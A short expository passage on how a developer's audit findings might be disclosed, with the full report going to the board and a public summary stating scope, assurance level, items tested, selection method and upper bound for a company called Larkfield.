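Developers will want to keep parts of a report confidential, and some findings could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the board the full report and the public a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The summary should also include the number of items tested, how they were selected and the upper bound. These facts reveal no weakness in Larkfield's security, and without them outsiders can't tell how much of the company's record the conclusion covers.
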